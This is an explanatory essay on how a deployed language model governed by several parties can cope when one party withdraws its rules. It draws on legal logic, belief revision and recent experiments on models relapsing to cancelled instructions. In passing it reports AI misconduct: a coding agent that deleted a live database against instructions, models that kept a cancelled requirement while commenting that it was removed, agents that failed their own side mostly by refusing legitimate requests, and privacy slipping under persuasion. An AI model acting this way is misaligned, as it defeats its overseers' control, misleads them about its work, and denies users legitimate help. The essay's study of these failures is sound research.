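# Revocable consent and the stability of AI systems governed by many parties

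## What does it mean for a party to withdraw its rules from a deployed model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A company builds one by adjusting billions of numbers inside it, called weights, using first a huge body of writing and then examples of the conduct the company wants. The model is deployed once outsiders can use it, whether in a chat window or inside another product. Every deployed model works under rules about what it may say and do, and for the best-known models, the company that built them writes most of those rules. Other parties, such as states, hospitals, regulators and groups of users, have an obvious interest in writing some of them too. They might agree to do so only if they could withdraw whenever they liked. The model would then have to behave sensibly even though some of its rules could be removed at any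 moment.

Suppose three bodies set the rules for a model that answers patients' medical questions. A hospital group permits the model to discuss a patient's own test results and to quote doses from the hospital's drug list. A regulator forbids it to tell anyone to start, stop or change a prescription medicine. A patients' association forbids it to pass anything a patient writes to insurers or employers, and requires it to say in plain words how sure it is. Each body is a governing party, meaning a body or person whose rules a deployed model should follow. If the hospital group leaves, what has to change depends first on where its rules were stored.

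### Where the rules sit

The easiest place to put a rule is in text that the model reads at run time. The operator places a block of instructions, called the system prompt, before each conversation. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe such instructions as a stack: the model's provider writes the top layer, a product's developer adds the next, the user adds preferences at the bottom, and none of them can see everything the others wrote. Deleting a rule from the stack takes seconds, but the model's behaviour may not follow the text. Of the 287 papers that Neumann and colleagues reviewed, some report that ranking the instructions keeps behaviour consistent, while others find that models break explicit directives, obey the lower-ranked of two instructions, or answer less stably when someone reorders the list. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*,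 calls reliance on such text "Pretty Please" enforcement, citing a coding agent that deleted a live database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

Rules can also sit outside the model, in filters that screen its input and output and in permission checks that stand between it and tools such as a patient database. Baracaldo recommends a design long used in computer security, in which software intercepts each action, looks up the relevant rules in a separate store, and allows or blocks the action. An administrator can remove a rule from that store without changing the model. This is about as simple as withdrawal can be, but it suits only some rules. A permission check works well for a ban on sending records to insurers, but not for a duty to state uncertainty in plain words, because judging whether an answer complies probably takes another language model, which makes errors of its own.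 Copies left outside the store can also cause errors. Baracaldo points out that ShieldAgent, a guard program that plans using stored interactions once considered safe, can go wrong if someone's access has since ended, for instance because they left the company.

A rule is hardest to withdraw once it has been trained into the model's weights. A developer can train a model on examples that follow the regulator's ban until it declines to discuss prescription changes even without a written instruction. There is then no text to delete, and removing one party's contribution from the weights is a separate research problem. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026), a paper on AI in creative communities, distinguishes consent to training, which determines whether someone's work may be used, from governance of the resulting model, which determines who may modify, deploy or withdraw it, and on what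 conditions. A hospital group that revokes its consent to training may never have had a say over the finished model.

Important rules will often be implemented in several places. The regulator's ban may appear in the system prompt, in an output filter and in trained habits, so a letter of withdrawal can settle the matter between the parties well before the model changes.

### What counts as withdrawal

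A party gives revocable consent to a shared arrangement if it may end its agreement without asking the others. It withdraws when it uses that freedom to remove all its rules from the arrangement. The net rules are the rules in force once every addition, change and withdrawal has taken effect.

Withdrawing rules is a stronger act than amending them or using a veto. If the regulator narrows its ban so that the model may help with repeat prescriptions, it has amended a rule and remains a governing party with a say in later decisions. If the patients' association blocks a planned link to a pharmacy's ordering system, it has used a veto, which stops one decision and leaves the existing rules unchanged.

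Switching a model off is much harsher than withdrawing rules from it, and it is the subject of one of the most fully worked-out proposals for sharing power over a deployed agent (a model that takes actions as well as talking). *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes an agent that runs on a computing licence that expires at the end of each period. Before each renewal, verified people spend a special currency on letting the agent run or on halting it. The support on each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total. Five supporters who give 4 each spend 20 in total and count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while a single objector who gives 36 counts for only 36. The agent runs if support for running exceeds support for halting by more than a threshold. The designer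 can set this threshold higher for starting than for continuing, so that the agent does not switch on and off repeatedly. An outside safety certificate can stop the agent regardless of the vote.

Nobody in this scheme contributes rules, though. A stakeholder who drops out changes the odds that the agent runs, and perhaps how much computing power it gets, but not its instructions. When a party withdraws its rules from a deployed model, the model keeps running, and the open question is how it behaves.

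The effect of a withdrawal depends partly on the kind of rule withdrawn. When the regulator leaves, a prohibition disappears and the model may do more. It may now tell a patient to halve a dose, unless another party's rule or its own training prevents it. The model may do less when the hospital group leaves, because permissions disappear. It might refuse to discuss a blood test that it discussed with the same patient yesterday. This assumes that the model treats anything not permitted as forbidden. If it instead treats anything not forbidden as permitted, removing a permission changes nothing, so parties who never agreed on a default cannot know what an exit will do. Patients notice a refusal at once, but bad advice about a dose may go unnoticed until somebody is ill.

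### Measuring what an exit changes

A little notation helps. Number the parties 1 to n and write R_i for the set of rules that party i currently supplies. The net rules are everything in R_1, R_2 and so on up to R_n, taken together. If party i leaves, the net rules are everything in the remaining sets, which means that a rule two parties both supplied stays in force when one of them goes. Now take a fixed collection of test cases and run the model on all of them twice, once under the old net rules and once under the new. The disruption caused by i's exit is the share of cases on which behaviour changes:

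D_i = (test cases on which behaviour differs after i's exit) ÷ (all test cases)

"Behaviour" needs a coarse definition, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice. For the medical model, one might sort answers into full answers, answers with a warning, referrals to a doctor, and refusals. If the hospital group's exit changes the kind of answer on 120 of 1,000 test questions, D is 0.12. Some of those changes will be noise, which one can estimate by running the model twice under identical rules.

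D alone can mislead in both directions, because a high D may include changes that the withdrawal was meant to cause, and a low D may hide changes that should have happened but did not. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 questions concern test results or doses, the subjects of the hospital's permissions, and 90 of the 120 changed answers are to those questions. Those 90 changes are intended. The other 30 are side effects on questions about subjects the hospital's rules never covered, such as sleep or diet, and such side effects are the reason to worry about exit. The answers to the remaining 60 questions about test results or doses should have changed but did not, so the model is still behaving as if the hospital group had not left, which is the failure that experiments on withdrawn instructions look for.

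Coherence and predictability also underlie the numbers. A model is coherent if it can follow all the rules in force together and treats like cases alike. It is predictable to the extent that the parties and users can work out how it will behave from what they know of it. A model can be predictable without being coherent. For example, if two of its rules contradict each other and it always follows the regulator's, its rules are incoherent, but anyone who knows which rule it follows can predict its behaviour.

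A measure close to D_i already exists for whole models. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 61 small models from academic laboratories and combined up to 32 of them into single systems. For 16 of the models, they measured how much each one added to a combined system's performance, across six methods of combination and two tests. They found no consistent link between how well a model performed on its own and how much it added (every correlation was below 0.18). The study measured the performance gained from adding models, not the change in behaviour caused by withdrawing rules. But if anything similar holds for rules, the size of a party's rulebook is a poor guide to the disruption its exit would cause, and that disruption has to be tested directly.

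### How much joint governance exists

Present systems mostly rank parties. Under the chain of command in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user has an authority level, and the model should favour the higher one when two conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) extends the idea to any number of levels by attaching a privilege number to each instruction at run time. Ranking determines whom the model should obey in a conflict, but it does not give lower-ranked parties a part in writing the rules above them. A developer that deletes its own system prompt withdraws, in a narrow sense, from an arrangement whose main terms it never helped to set.

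So far, governments have mainly read system prompts rather than contributed rules to them. Neumann and colleagues describe a 2025 United States executive order that lets vendors disclose a system prompt as evidence of ideological neutrality, and a voluntary European Union code under which evaluators receive the system prompts of the most advanced models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a closer parallel, federated governance, in which several organisations run their own agents in a shared environment under a multilateral agreement. An organisation that leaves such an agreement can take its agent with it, which the hospital group cannot do because it shares a single medical model with the other parties.

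*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) sets out the fullest political design. It gives a role to seven kinds of stakeholder, including technical practitioners, elected representatives, industry and affected communities. Their power grows with the risk. Low-risk uses get public comment and hearings, medium-risk uses get citizen panels, and high-risk uses get binding co-governance, with vetoes and access to appeals. The plan has four phases, starting with two years of constitutional groundwork and municipal pilots, and extends mandatory oversight to medium-risk uses between the fourth and sixth years. When the groups' assessments of a risk diverge too far, they must first deliberate and then check whether their different weightings change the result. If they still cannot agree, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities prevails. In the medical case, that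 would usually favour the patients' association.

The scheme gives parties vetoes, appeals and temporary suspensions to use in disagreements while they remain members, but no right to leave and take their rules with them. Sahoo and Chhawacharia also concede that there are few ways to compel powerful companies or states to comply, and the scheme has not been put into practice.

Feng and colleagues come closest to building a system that a party can leave. Each contribution stays a separate model, so a contributor can remove it from the pool and the operators can rebuild the system without it. But they assembled and ran everything themselves, and they write that their work "does not implement collective governance." So jointly governed models with a formal right of exit are still mostly proposals.

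### Several users, one model

The available evidence covers how models handle several users at once, before any of them withdraws. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 26 models in simulated workplaces. In one set of scenarios, 2 to 10 users with different levels of authority sent requests, some of them incompatible, under a stated rule that higher authority wins. The researchers used 304 scenarios to check whether models picked the right requests and 1,298 to check whether they carried them out. In another 216 scenarios, the model guarded a confidential resource with an explicit list of authorised people while others tried to persuade it to let them in. In a final 216, the model had to find a meeting time that suited everyone who had to attend.

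Nearly every model followed instructions less well when users' requests conflicted. GLM-5.3, the best model overall, satisfied 94.2% of the checkable requirements when requests agreed and 91.2% when they clashed. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4% to 82.0%, and the older Claude-Haiku-4.5 from 86% to 62%. Several models also got worse at protecting private information as conversations grew longer. Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol kept a score of 99.9, but it gave authorised people what they asked for only 60.4% of the time. Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. The best model succeeded in 80.1% of cases, and results were worse for larger groups. When the researchers had a single organiser speak for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models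 they tried, so much of the difficulty lay in keeping track of separate people.

In a control experiment more directly relevant to exit, they reran the guarding scenarios without the other speakers, leaving the system prompt and the scripted attack unchanged. In the table, privacy is the percentage of unauthorised people who learned nothing secret, and service is the percentage of authorised people who got what they asked for.

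| Model | Privacy, others present | Privacy, alone | Service, others present | Service, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

Behaviour changed even though the rules about access were the same in both conditions. For GPT-5.2, each measure shifted by more than thirty points. The privacy measure rose for some models and fell for others. This looks much like the 30 collateral changes in the medical example, but it is not a withdrawal, because the missing speakers were absent from the start and had made requests rather than set rules. The controls also cover only four models, none of them among the newest in the study.

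A smaller result supports the same conclusion. When job titles contradicted the stated authority levels, so that an intern might outrank a director, Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models' accuracy barely changed. Some models apparently judge authority partly by job title even when told otherwise, so they may still give weight to a regulator's rules after the regulator has withdrawn them.

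Results also depend mainly on the model in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), which tests an agent representing one party against a counterparty who probes and pressures it. Of 13 models, nine failed the party they represented in at most 19.5% of runs and three in at least 53.6%, with one in between. The worst three failed mainly by refusing their own side's legitimate requests. Models from the same company could differ widely, with one Qwen model in the better group and another in the worse. The same withdrawal of rules might well leave one model too permissive and another useless. Yang and colleagues list two related subjects for future work, the revocation of permissions and whether each person's information stays properly separate when users enter, leave or change roles.

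## What is left of a shared set of rules when one party's rules are removed?

Judging how well a model copes with a withdrawal requires knowing what it should do afterwards, and the remaining rules do not always settle that. Striking out R_i and keeping the rest can achieve less than the departing party wanted, or change more than anyone expected, because rules refer to one another and some follow from others without being written down. Legal philosophers encountered this problem in the repeal of statutes, and much of the useful theory began with them.

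### Deleting a rule without ending its effect

Suppose the regulator lets the medical model quote doses from any public document, and the patients' association adds a definition under which the hospital group's drug list counts as a public document. Neither body wrote that the model may quote the drug list, but that permission follows from the two rules together. In *Sobre el concepto de orden jurídico* ("On the concept of a legal order"), Alchourrón and Bulygin count such unwritten results as part of the law, because they define a legal system as a set of norms that contains all its own logical consequences, a property logicians call closure.

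Adding a rule to a closed system always produces one definite new system, made up of the old rules, the new one and whatever follows from them jointly. Removing a rule, which lawyers call derogation, does not always leave one definite system. It does if the rule has no duplicate and nothing else implies it, in which case everything that depended on the rule is also removed. But if the rule is unwritten and follows from two others, at least one of those has to be removed too, and Alchourrón and Bulygin find no logical ground for choosing between them.

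A withdrawal removes only the rules that the departing party wrote, so it is always clear which rules remain. But the withdrawal may not have the effect the party wanted. Suppose the hospital group leaves and expects the model to stop using its drug list. The administrator deletes the hospital's rule that the model may quote doses from the list, but the regulator's permission and the association's definition together still imply that it may. Someone would have to repeal one of those two rules to change this, and neither the regulator nor the association has left.

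Legislatures face the same difficulty when they end a statute with a clause repealing every provision that conflicts with it. Alchourrón and Bulygin warn that such a clause can split one legal system into several rival ones. They note that in drafting guidelines from 1970, the Austrian chancellery told officials to name each repealed provision but gave no reason. An exit agreement that cancelled "everything giving effect to the departing party's rules" would have the same flaw.

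Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) give a Brazilian example in *Normative Change*. One rule makes Brasília the capital, and another puts the federal administration in the capital. A new rule then places the administration in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with each old rule alone but contradicts the two together. Lawmakers could give up either old rule or both, and the choice affects other rules that mention the capital, such as a budget for housing the administration there.

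### Why somebody has to rank the rules

The general theory dates from 1985, when Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, in *On the logic of theory change*, brought together earlier work on legal codes and on changes of belief. It now goes by their initials, AGM. One of its main operations, contraction, takes a closed set of statements K and a statement p, and returns a smaller closed set from which p no longer follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets out the calculation. Start by listing every part of K that does not imply p but would imply it if one put back anything more from K. These parts are the remainders. Then pick the best remainder, or several if they tie, and keep only what the chosen ones have in common:

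K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

Here K ⊥ p is the set of remainders, γ is the selection function that picks the best of them, and ⋂ is the intersection of those it picks.

The drug list case is small enough to work through using only the written rules. The regulator's permission (a) and the association's definition (b) together imply that the model may quote the drug list (c). If the parties want to remove c, there are two remainders, {a} and {b}, each of which gives up exactly one rule. If they keep a, the drug list no longer counts as public, but the model can still quote other public documents. If they keep b, the model loses its permission to quote doses from any public document, which could affect hundreds of answers. If they cannot decide and select both remainders, they keep only the rules that {a} and {b} share. There are none, so they lose both.

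If c follows by k separate routes, each needing its own pair of rules, then stopping c from following means removing one rule from each pair. There are 2^k minimal ways to do this, so three routes give 8 options and ten give 1,024.

So the choice has to come from outside logic. Alchourrón and Makinson's *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981) shows how a partial ordering of a code's rules, which may leave some pairs unranked, can single out one remainder. If the regulator's rules outrank the association's, {a} is kept and the definition is dropped. But in a jointly governed model, ranking the rules this way amounts to ranking the parties, some of whom may have joined only on condition that they were equals.

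Lawyers have ways of ordering rules that do not depend on rank, such as preferring the later rule or the more specific one, but these can conflict. Maranhão and colleagues imagine a new statute that lets private operators of federal roads exploit the roadside commercially, while an older rule gives electricity distributors the right to use the roadside for their lines. Preferring the later rule would let the operator charge the distributor a fee. Preferring the more specific rule seems to favour the distributor, but one could argue that the statute about roads is the more specific of the two.

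Another approach ranks statements by usefulness, which AGM theorists call entrenchment, and gives up the least entrenched first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the standard conditions on entrenchment imply that any two statements are comparable. A hospital group, a regulator and a patients' association would find it hard to rank every rule against every other. They probably need to rank only those rules that jointly imply something a party might later want to end.

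Alchourrón and Bulygin thought that ties between equally reasonable options were fairly rare, because jurists usually find a practical reason to prefer one. This is somewhat reassuring, but a legal system has courts and scholars to make the choice and publish it. A deployed model has to answer the next patient within seconds, and if the parties have not chosen, the model or whoever edits its prompt has to choose.

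### Why authorship has to stay on record

The AGM theory of contraction for closed sets requires recovery, which is awkward when a party might come back. Recovery means that if p is removed and then restored, everything removed with it must return. Suppose the parties ended the permission to quote the drug list by giving up the association's definition. Under recovery, they would still keep one consequence of that definition, namely that if the model may quote the drug list, then the list is a public document. If the hospital group returned and restored its permission, this conditional would bring back the association's definition, even though the association had not agreed to it again.

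The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar oddity. A reader believes a book that says Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any child. Later, a reliable source tells the reader that she had a child. Recovery would also restore the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, which seems wrong.

Logicians can avoid this by working on a base, the list of statements that stand on their own, and discarding derived statements once they lose their support. A set of rules with named authors fits this description well. However, Maranhão and colleagues point out that contracting a base sometimes removes too much. If the hospital group had written a single rule permitting the model to discuss test results and doses, the parties could not remove the part about doses without losing the whole rule. Contracting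 the closed set could have kept the part about test results. Writing short rules that each cover one thing reduces this loss.

AGM's conditions also give unrelated rules little protection. When a new statement contradicts the old set, they permit an operation that discards the whole old set and keeps only the new statement. Later logicians added a requirement of relevance. They divide the statements into groups that share no basic terms, so that a change in one group leaves the others alone, and they have proved that every closed set has a unique finest division. For the medical model, this method would separate rules about diet from rules about the drug list, provided that no definition links them. The parties could then work out which rules an exit could affect. The model's behaviour may not follow the same boundaries, and the 30 side effects in the hospital group's imagined exit would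 be evidence that it does not.

### An exception that points to nothing

Removing ordinary rules from a consistent list can leave gaps but cannot create a contradiction, because a smaller list implies less. If some rules have exceptions that refer to other rules, removing a rule can create a contradiction.

Suppose the patients' association forbids the model to disclose a patient's records to anyone the patient has not named. The hospital group requires the model to answer questions from treating doctors, except where the association's prohibition applies. If the association then leaves, the hospital group's exception refers to a prohibition that no longer exists. The administrator could drop the exception, preserve it by copying the old prohibition into the hospital group's rule, or suspend that rule until the hospital group rewrites it.

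| Treatment | Question from a doctor the patient has named | Question from a doctor the patient has not named |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exit | Must answer | Must not answer |
| Drop the exception | Must answer | Must answer |
| Keep a frozen copy | Must answer | No rule |
| Suspend the hospital's rule | No rule | No rule |

Dropping the exception is the most literal reading. With no prohibition left to trigger it, the exception never applies, so the model must answer every treating doctor. But this gives the hospital group a broader rule than it ever agreed to, even though the group changed nothing. Deleting one party's rules can also make the remaining rules conflict. Suppose the regulator separately forbids the model to show psychiatric records to doctors the patient has not named. While the association was a member, the hospital's exception prevented a conflict with this rule. Now the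 hospital's rule requires the model to answer such a doctor and the regulator's rule forbids it.

A frozen copy avoids that clash, but it keeps part of the association's rule in force after the association has withdrawn its consent. The association can no longer update the wording, and it may have left because it thought the rule was out of date. A frozen exception also protects less than it seems to. It limits the hospital's instruction to answer but doesn't forbid answering, so the original ban is still gone for doctors the patient did not name and for anyone else who might ask.

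Suspension is consistent with what both parties agreed to, since the hospital group never consented to its rule without the exception. The burden falls on doctors who had the patient's permission all along. Suspension also lets a party disable someone else's rule by leaving. A hospital group that foresaw this would stop writing exceptions that defer to others.

How much the choice matters depends on what the model does when no rule applies. In a set of 1,000 questions from treating doctors, 800 come from doctors the patient has named. If the model refuses whenever no rule tells it to answer, dropping the exception changes 200 answers (disruption D = 0.2), freezing it changes none (D = 0), and suspending the hospital's rule changes 800 (D = 0.8). If the model instead answers whenever no rule forbids it, every treatment changes the same 200 answers, because all the doctors now get a reply.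 The choice of treatment therefore makes no difference under a permissive default, and anyone worried about privacy would do better to argue about the default than the exception.

The hospital group could have avoided the problem by writing the exception out in full, as "answer treating doctors, except those the patient has not named". This wording and the cross-reference produce the same behaviour while the association remains, but different behaviour once it leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When both learn that the party will not back it, Abe still expects her to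 vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Maranhão and colleagues argue similarly that two legal codes with identical consequences today can have different consequences after the same amendment. Testing a model before a party leaves therefore cannot show whether its rules contain a cross-reference that the exit will break. Someone has to read the rules to find out, or the parties have to agree on fallback rules in advance.

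### Surviving support

In the 1970s, computer scientists built programs that keep the kind of record these cases need. Doyle (1977) described one in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*. It stores the justification for each belief and uses these records to update the whole set when someone retracts an assumption. Doyle (1979) developed the idea in *A Truth Maintenance System* and stressed that a reasoning program must still choose between alternative systems of beliefs, so it needs a ranking as well as the records.

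Whenever the reasoning program draws a conclusion, it passes the truth maintenance system that conclusion and the statements used to justify it. A conclusion may collect several justifications this way. If someone retracts a statement, the system cancels every justification that relied on it and removes any conclusion left without a valid justification. It then repeats the check for conclusions that relied on the removed ones.

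This gives a clear answer in a case that plain deletion handles badly. Suppose the medical model refuses to send records to employers for two reasons: the association's ban and a data-protection rule from the regulator. If the association leaves, its ban no longer justifies the refusal, but the regulator's rule still does, so the model should go on refusing. The regulator's rule is a surviving support, meaning a reason or authority for an action that remains valid after another has gone. If the regulator leaves too, the refusal loses its last support, and so does any filter setting that an engineer based on the refusal.

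A useful record has to show how the reasons combine. The association's ban and the regulator's rule are each enough to require the refusal, so the model still refuses if one of them leaves. Permission to send a patient's records to researchers, however, might depend on the agreement of both the hospital group and the association, and would then end as soon as either left. A list of the parties behind each rule would not show this difference, and an administrator working from it would probably get one of the two cases wrong.

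Circular support can keep a rule in force after its original source has left. Suppose the association's ban led the hospital group to classify certain records as confidential. The developer then set a filter to block whatever the hospital group classified as confidential, and the hospital group later began to classify records according to what the filter blocked. After the association leaves, the classification and the filter are justified only by each other. Doyle's system rules out such circles because it requires beliefs to have a well-founded basis.

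A party can take its rules with it only if somebody recorded which rules were its own. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, contrasts the foundations theory, under which people give up any belief that has lost its justification, with the coherence theory, under which they keep as many beliefs as fit together, regardless of where those beliefs came from. Gärdenfors had argued for the coherence approach, and Doyle replied that this exaggerated the difference between the two. The coherence theory has much to recommend it for a single person's beliefs, since few people remember why they believe most things, but it suits revocable consent badly. The association's ban usually fits with everybody else's rules, so a system that kept whatever fitted would keep the ban after the association had gone, and the association's right to withdraw would have very little effect.

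When rules are stored outside the model, it is easy to record the reasons for each one. Training leaves no such list in the weights. If a language model reads its rules as text, only experiments can show whether it keeps track of which rules still have support after one party's rules are removed.

### How the method of combination sets the cost of an exit

Many rules involve a number on which the parties disagree. Suppose five parties govern a model that buys supplies, and each limits what the model may spend without asking a person. Their limits are $100, $200, $250, $300 and $1,000. They could apply the strictest limit, the median (the middle value, or halfway between the two middle values when the number of parties is even) or the mean. How a party's exit affects the shared limit depends heavily on which they choose.

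| Who leaves | Strictest limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 250 | 370 |
| The party with 100 | 200 | 275 | 437.5 |
| The party with 200 | 100 | 275 | 412.5 |
| The party with 250 | 100 | 250 | 400 |
| The party with 300 | 100 | 225 | 387.5 |
| The party with 1,000 | 100 | 225 | 212.5 |

If the shared rule is the strictest limit, four of the five possible exits change nothing, but the exit of the party that set that limit doubles what the model may spend. No single exit moves the median by more than 25. Every exit changes the mean, which falls by 157.5 if the party with the highest limit leaves. The mean is a strange compromise even before anyone leaves, because one party's limit of 1,000 pulls it above the limits of the other four.

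Every party's bans are in force at once in the medical model, so prohibitions combine the way numerical limits do when the strictest one applies. Requiring a majority for each ban would make many exits harmless, but it would also override parties that feel strongly. A major advantage of the strictest limit is that the model never exceeds what any member has allowed, whereas the median of 250 already exceeds two members' limits.

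The median can also be sensitive to a single departure when the members are divided. It barely moves here because the middle values, 200, 250 and 300, are close together. If the limits were 100, 100, 500, 900 and 900, the median would be 500, and it would fall to 300 if one party with a limit of 900 left.

To promise stability in advance, the parties need a bound that holds whatever limits they happen to choose. The mean can provide one if they first agree on a permitted range. When a party with limit x leaves a group of n, the mean changes by

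|x − m| ÷ n

where m is the mean of the others' limits. With the figures above, the exit of the party with 1,000 gives (1,000 − 212.5) ÷ 5 = 157.5, as in the table. If every limit must lie between 0 and 1,000, no exit from a group of five can move the mean by more than 200, and no exit from a group of 500 can move it by more than 2.

Differential privacy is the exact form of this idea for procedures that involve chance. Computer scientists developed it so that an organisation could publish statistics without revealing whether any particular person's record was in the data. A procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for every set S of possible results and every member i,

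P(M with i gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M without i gives a result in S)

and the same holds with "with" and "without" exchanged. A small ε means that one member's presence hardly affects the odds of any result. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so a result that has a 20% chance without the member has at most about a 22.1% chance with it.

The usual method adds random noise in proportion to the largest change one member could cause. For the mean of five limits between 0 and 1,000 dollars, that change is 200 dollars, and at ε = 1 the noise would also average 200 dollars in size, which is far too large for a spending limit of 370 dollars. With 500 members, the noise would average 2 dollars, which is negligible. The exact guarantee therefore suits a model governed by a large group of users much better than one governed by a handful of institutions. A small group does better with a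 fixed range or a median and no noise, because a limit that depends on a random draw is hard to predict.

Any bound on the effect of a party's leaving also bounds the effect of its joining, because both effects are the difference between the result with the party and the result without it. If a party's departure can move the limit by at most 25, its arrival moved it by at most 25. If this holds for every limit the party might choose, the party can move the result by at most 50 by changing its limit, since a change is equivalent to leaving and rejoining with a new number. With the five limits above, the median stays between 200 and 300 whatever number any one party switches to. The party that asked for 1,000 could ask for 1,000,000 and the median would still be 250. This stability is good for everyone who relies on the limit, but it gives that party little reason to join.

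## Does a language model stop following a rule once it is told the rule is withdrawn?

Even if a party's exit settles which rules remain on paper, the model still has to stop following the withdrawn rules and keep following the rest. It may keep following a withdrawn rule, which researchers call relapse or revocation inertia, or it may drop something that should have stayed, such as a refusal that another party's rule still requires. In 2026, several researchers found that small models often make both errors. Larger models relapse much less on simple tasks but still make mistakes on harder ones. In most of these experiments, a single user both set and withdrew the rules, so the results are much better evidence of how well a model tracks changing rules than of how it handles several governing parties.

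### Relapse in a simple coding test

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, measured relapse with 67 short, scripted programming tasks. In each task, Zhu asked a model for a Python function, then added two, five or eight requirements, each to define an extra helper function with a particular name. The helpers could be empty, so the program did not need them. A later message cancelled one of these requirements, either immediately or after unrelated requests, such as one to note the function's running time. The model then wrote its code, and Zhu counted a relapse if the code still defined the cancelled helper.

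These are the relapse rates for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

| Helper functions required | Cancelled at once | Cancelled after unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

The model followed the requirements still in force about 98% of the time, so its typical mistake was to follow every requirement it had read, including those that had been cancelled. Further conversation after the cancellation made little difference. The relapse rate was about 23% immediately afterwards and no higher several messages later.

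This result is worrying for small models because a jointly governed model could easily have more than eight rules. But Zhu's requirements were identical except for the function names, so they were easy to confuse. A model might be less likely to confuse a ban on changing prescriptions with a duty to state uncertainty. On the other hand, Zhu cancelled only one requirement per script, whereas a departing party removes all its rules at once. The scripts were also all in Chinese and asked only for Python code.

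Some of the relapsing answers contained a false claim of compliance. In one, the code defined the cancelled function next to the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction". Comments like this misled a human annotator in four of 182 answers. To find out whether a withdrawal has worked, the parties therefore have to test the model's behaviour, as the disruption measure D does, rather than ask the model.

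Zhu found no relapses in two stronger models, Qwen3-Max (0 of 600 answers) and Kimi-K2.7-Code (0 of 594), so the true rate for each on this test is probably below about 0.5%. These results don't show that only small models relapse, because the models only had to leave out an empty function, which is about as simple as obeying a withdrawal can get.

### Harder tasks and stronger models

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including some recent commercial ones, on 414 tasks in arithmetic, coding, database queries and calls to software tools. The user revealed each task's details over several messages. In one version, nothing else happened. In a second, the user asked two questions about a requirement without changing it. In the other two, the user proposed a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, then accepted it in one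 version and rejected it in the other.

Accepted changes and rejected proposals both test whether a model can tell the requirements in force from those that somebody only mentioned. However, an accepted change is closer to an amendment than to a withdrawal, and a rejected proposal was never in force. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers for five of the models, pooled over the four kinds of task.

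| Model | No interruption | Questions only | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 31.9 | 25.8 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 45.7 | 44.0 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.8 | 55.3 | 50.2 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.0 | 60.9 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 62.1 | 58.2 |

Qwen3-8B, the model that relapsed in Zhu's test, lost almost 19 points when the user rejected a change. GPT-5.6 Luna lost nine, so stronger models are affected too. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better after an accepted change than with no interruption. It lost the most when the user only asked questions, mainly because its coding score fell from 88% to 58%. That drop can't be relapse, since no requirement had changed. Discussing a rule can apparently lower a strong model's score more than changing the rule does.

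Accuracy is also a less direct measure than Zhu's, because an answer can be wrong for many reasons. Chen and colleagues found that the new errors often contained the rejected or replaced requirement, which fits relapse but doesn't prove it in each case. Even when the whole task was in a single message instead of a long conversation, average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.2% if the message also proposed a change and rejected it.

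The strongest models did best on coding. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored at least 85% on all four versions of the coding tasks, but much lower on other tasks. Zhu's perfect results for strong models may therefore be partly due to the choice of coding as the test. Advice to patients is probably a harder case, since no program can check it and developers have had less reason to train models for it.

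### Deleting a rule and announcing its withdrawal

The most reliable remedy so far is to remove the withdrawn rule from everything the model reads. Zhu built ReBIND, a system that records every requirement in a ledger outside the model and marks those the user has cancelled. Before the model answers, ReBIND writes a new prompt containing the task and a numbered list of the requirements still in force. This prompt replaces the conversation, so the model never sees the cancelled requirements. Zhu found no relapses in 2,968 answers across all the test settings.

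With this method, 6.7% to 10.6% of the model's outputs were so badly formatted that the checking program could not read them as code. Even if every unreadable answer in a follow-up comparison were counted as a relapse, the compiled prompt would still have produced fewer relapses than the original conversation. Each finished task also used about one and a half times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. In a pilot with Kimi-K2.7-Code, about a fifth of the answers to compiled prompts were empty, so the method needs testing on each model.

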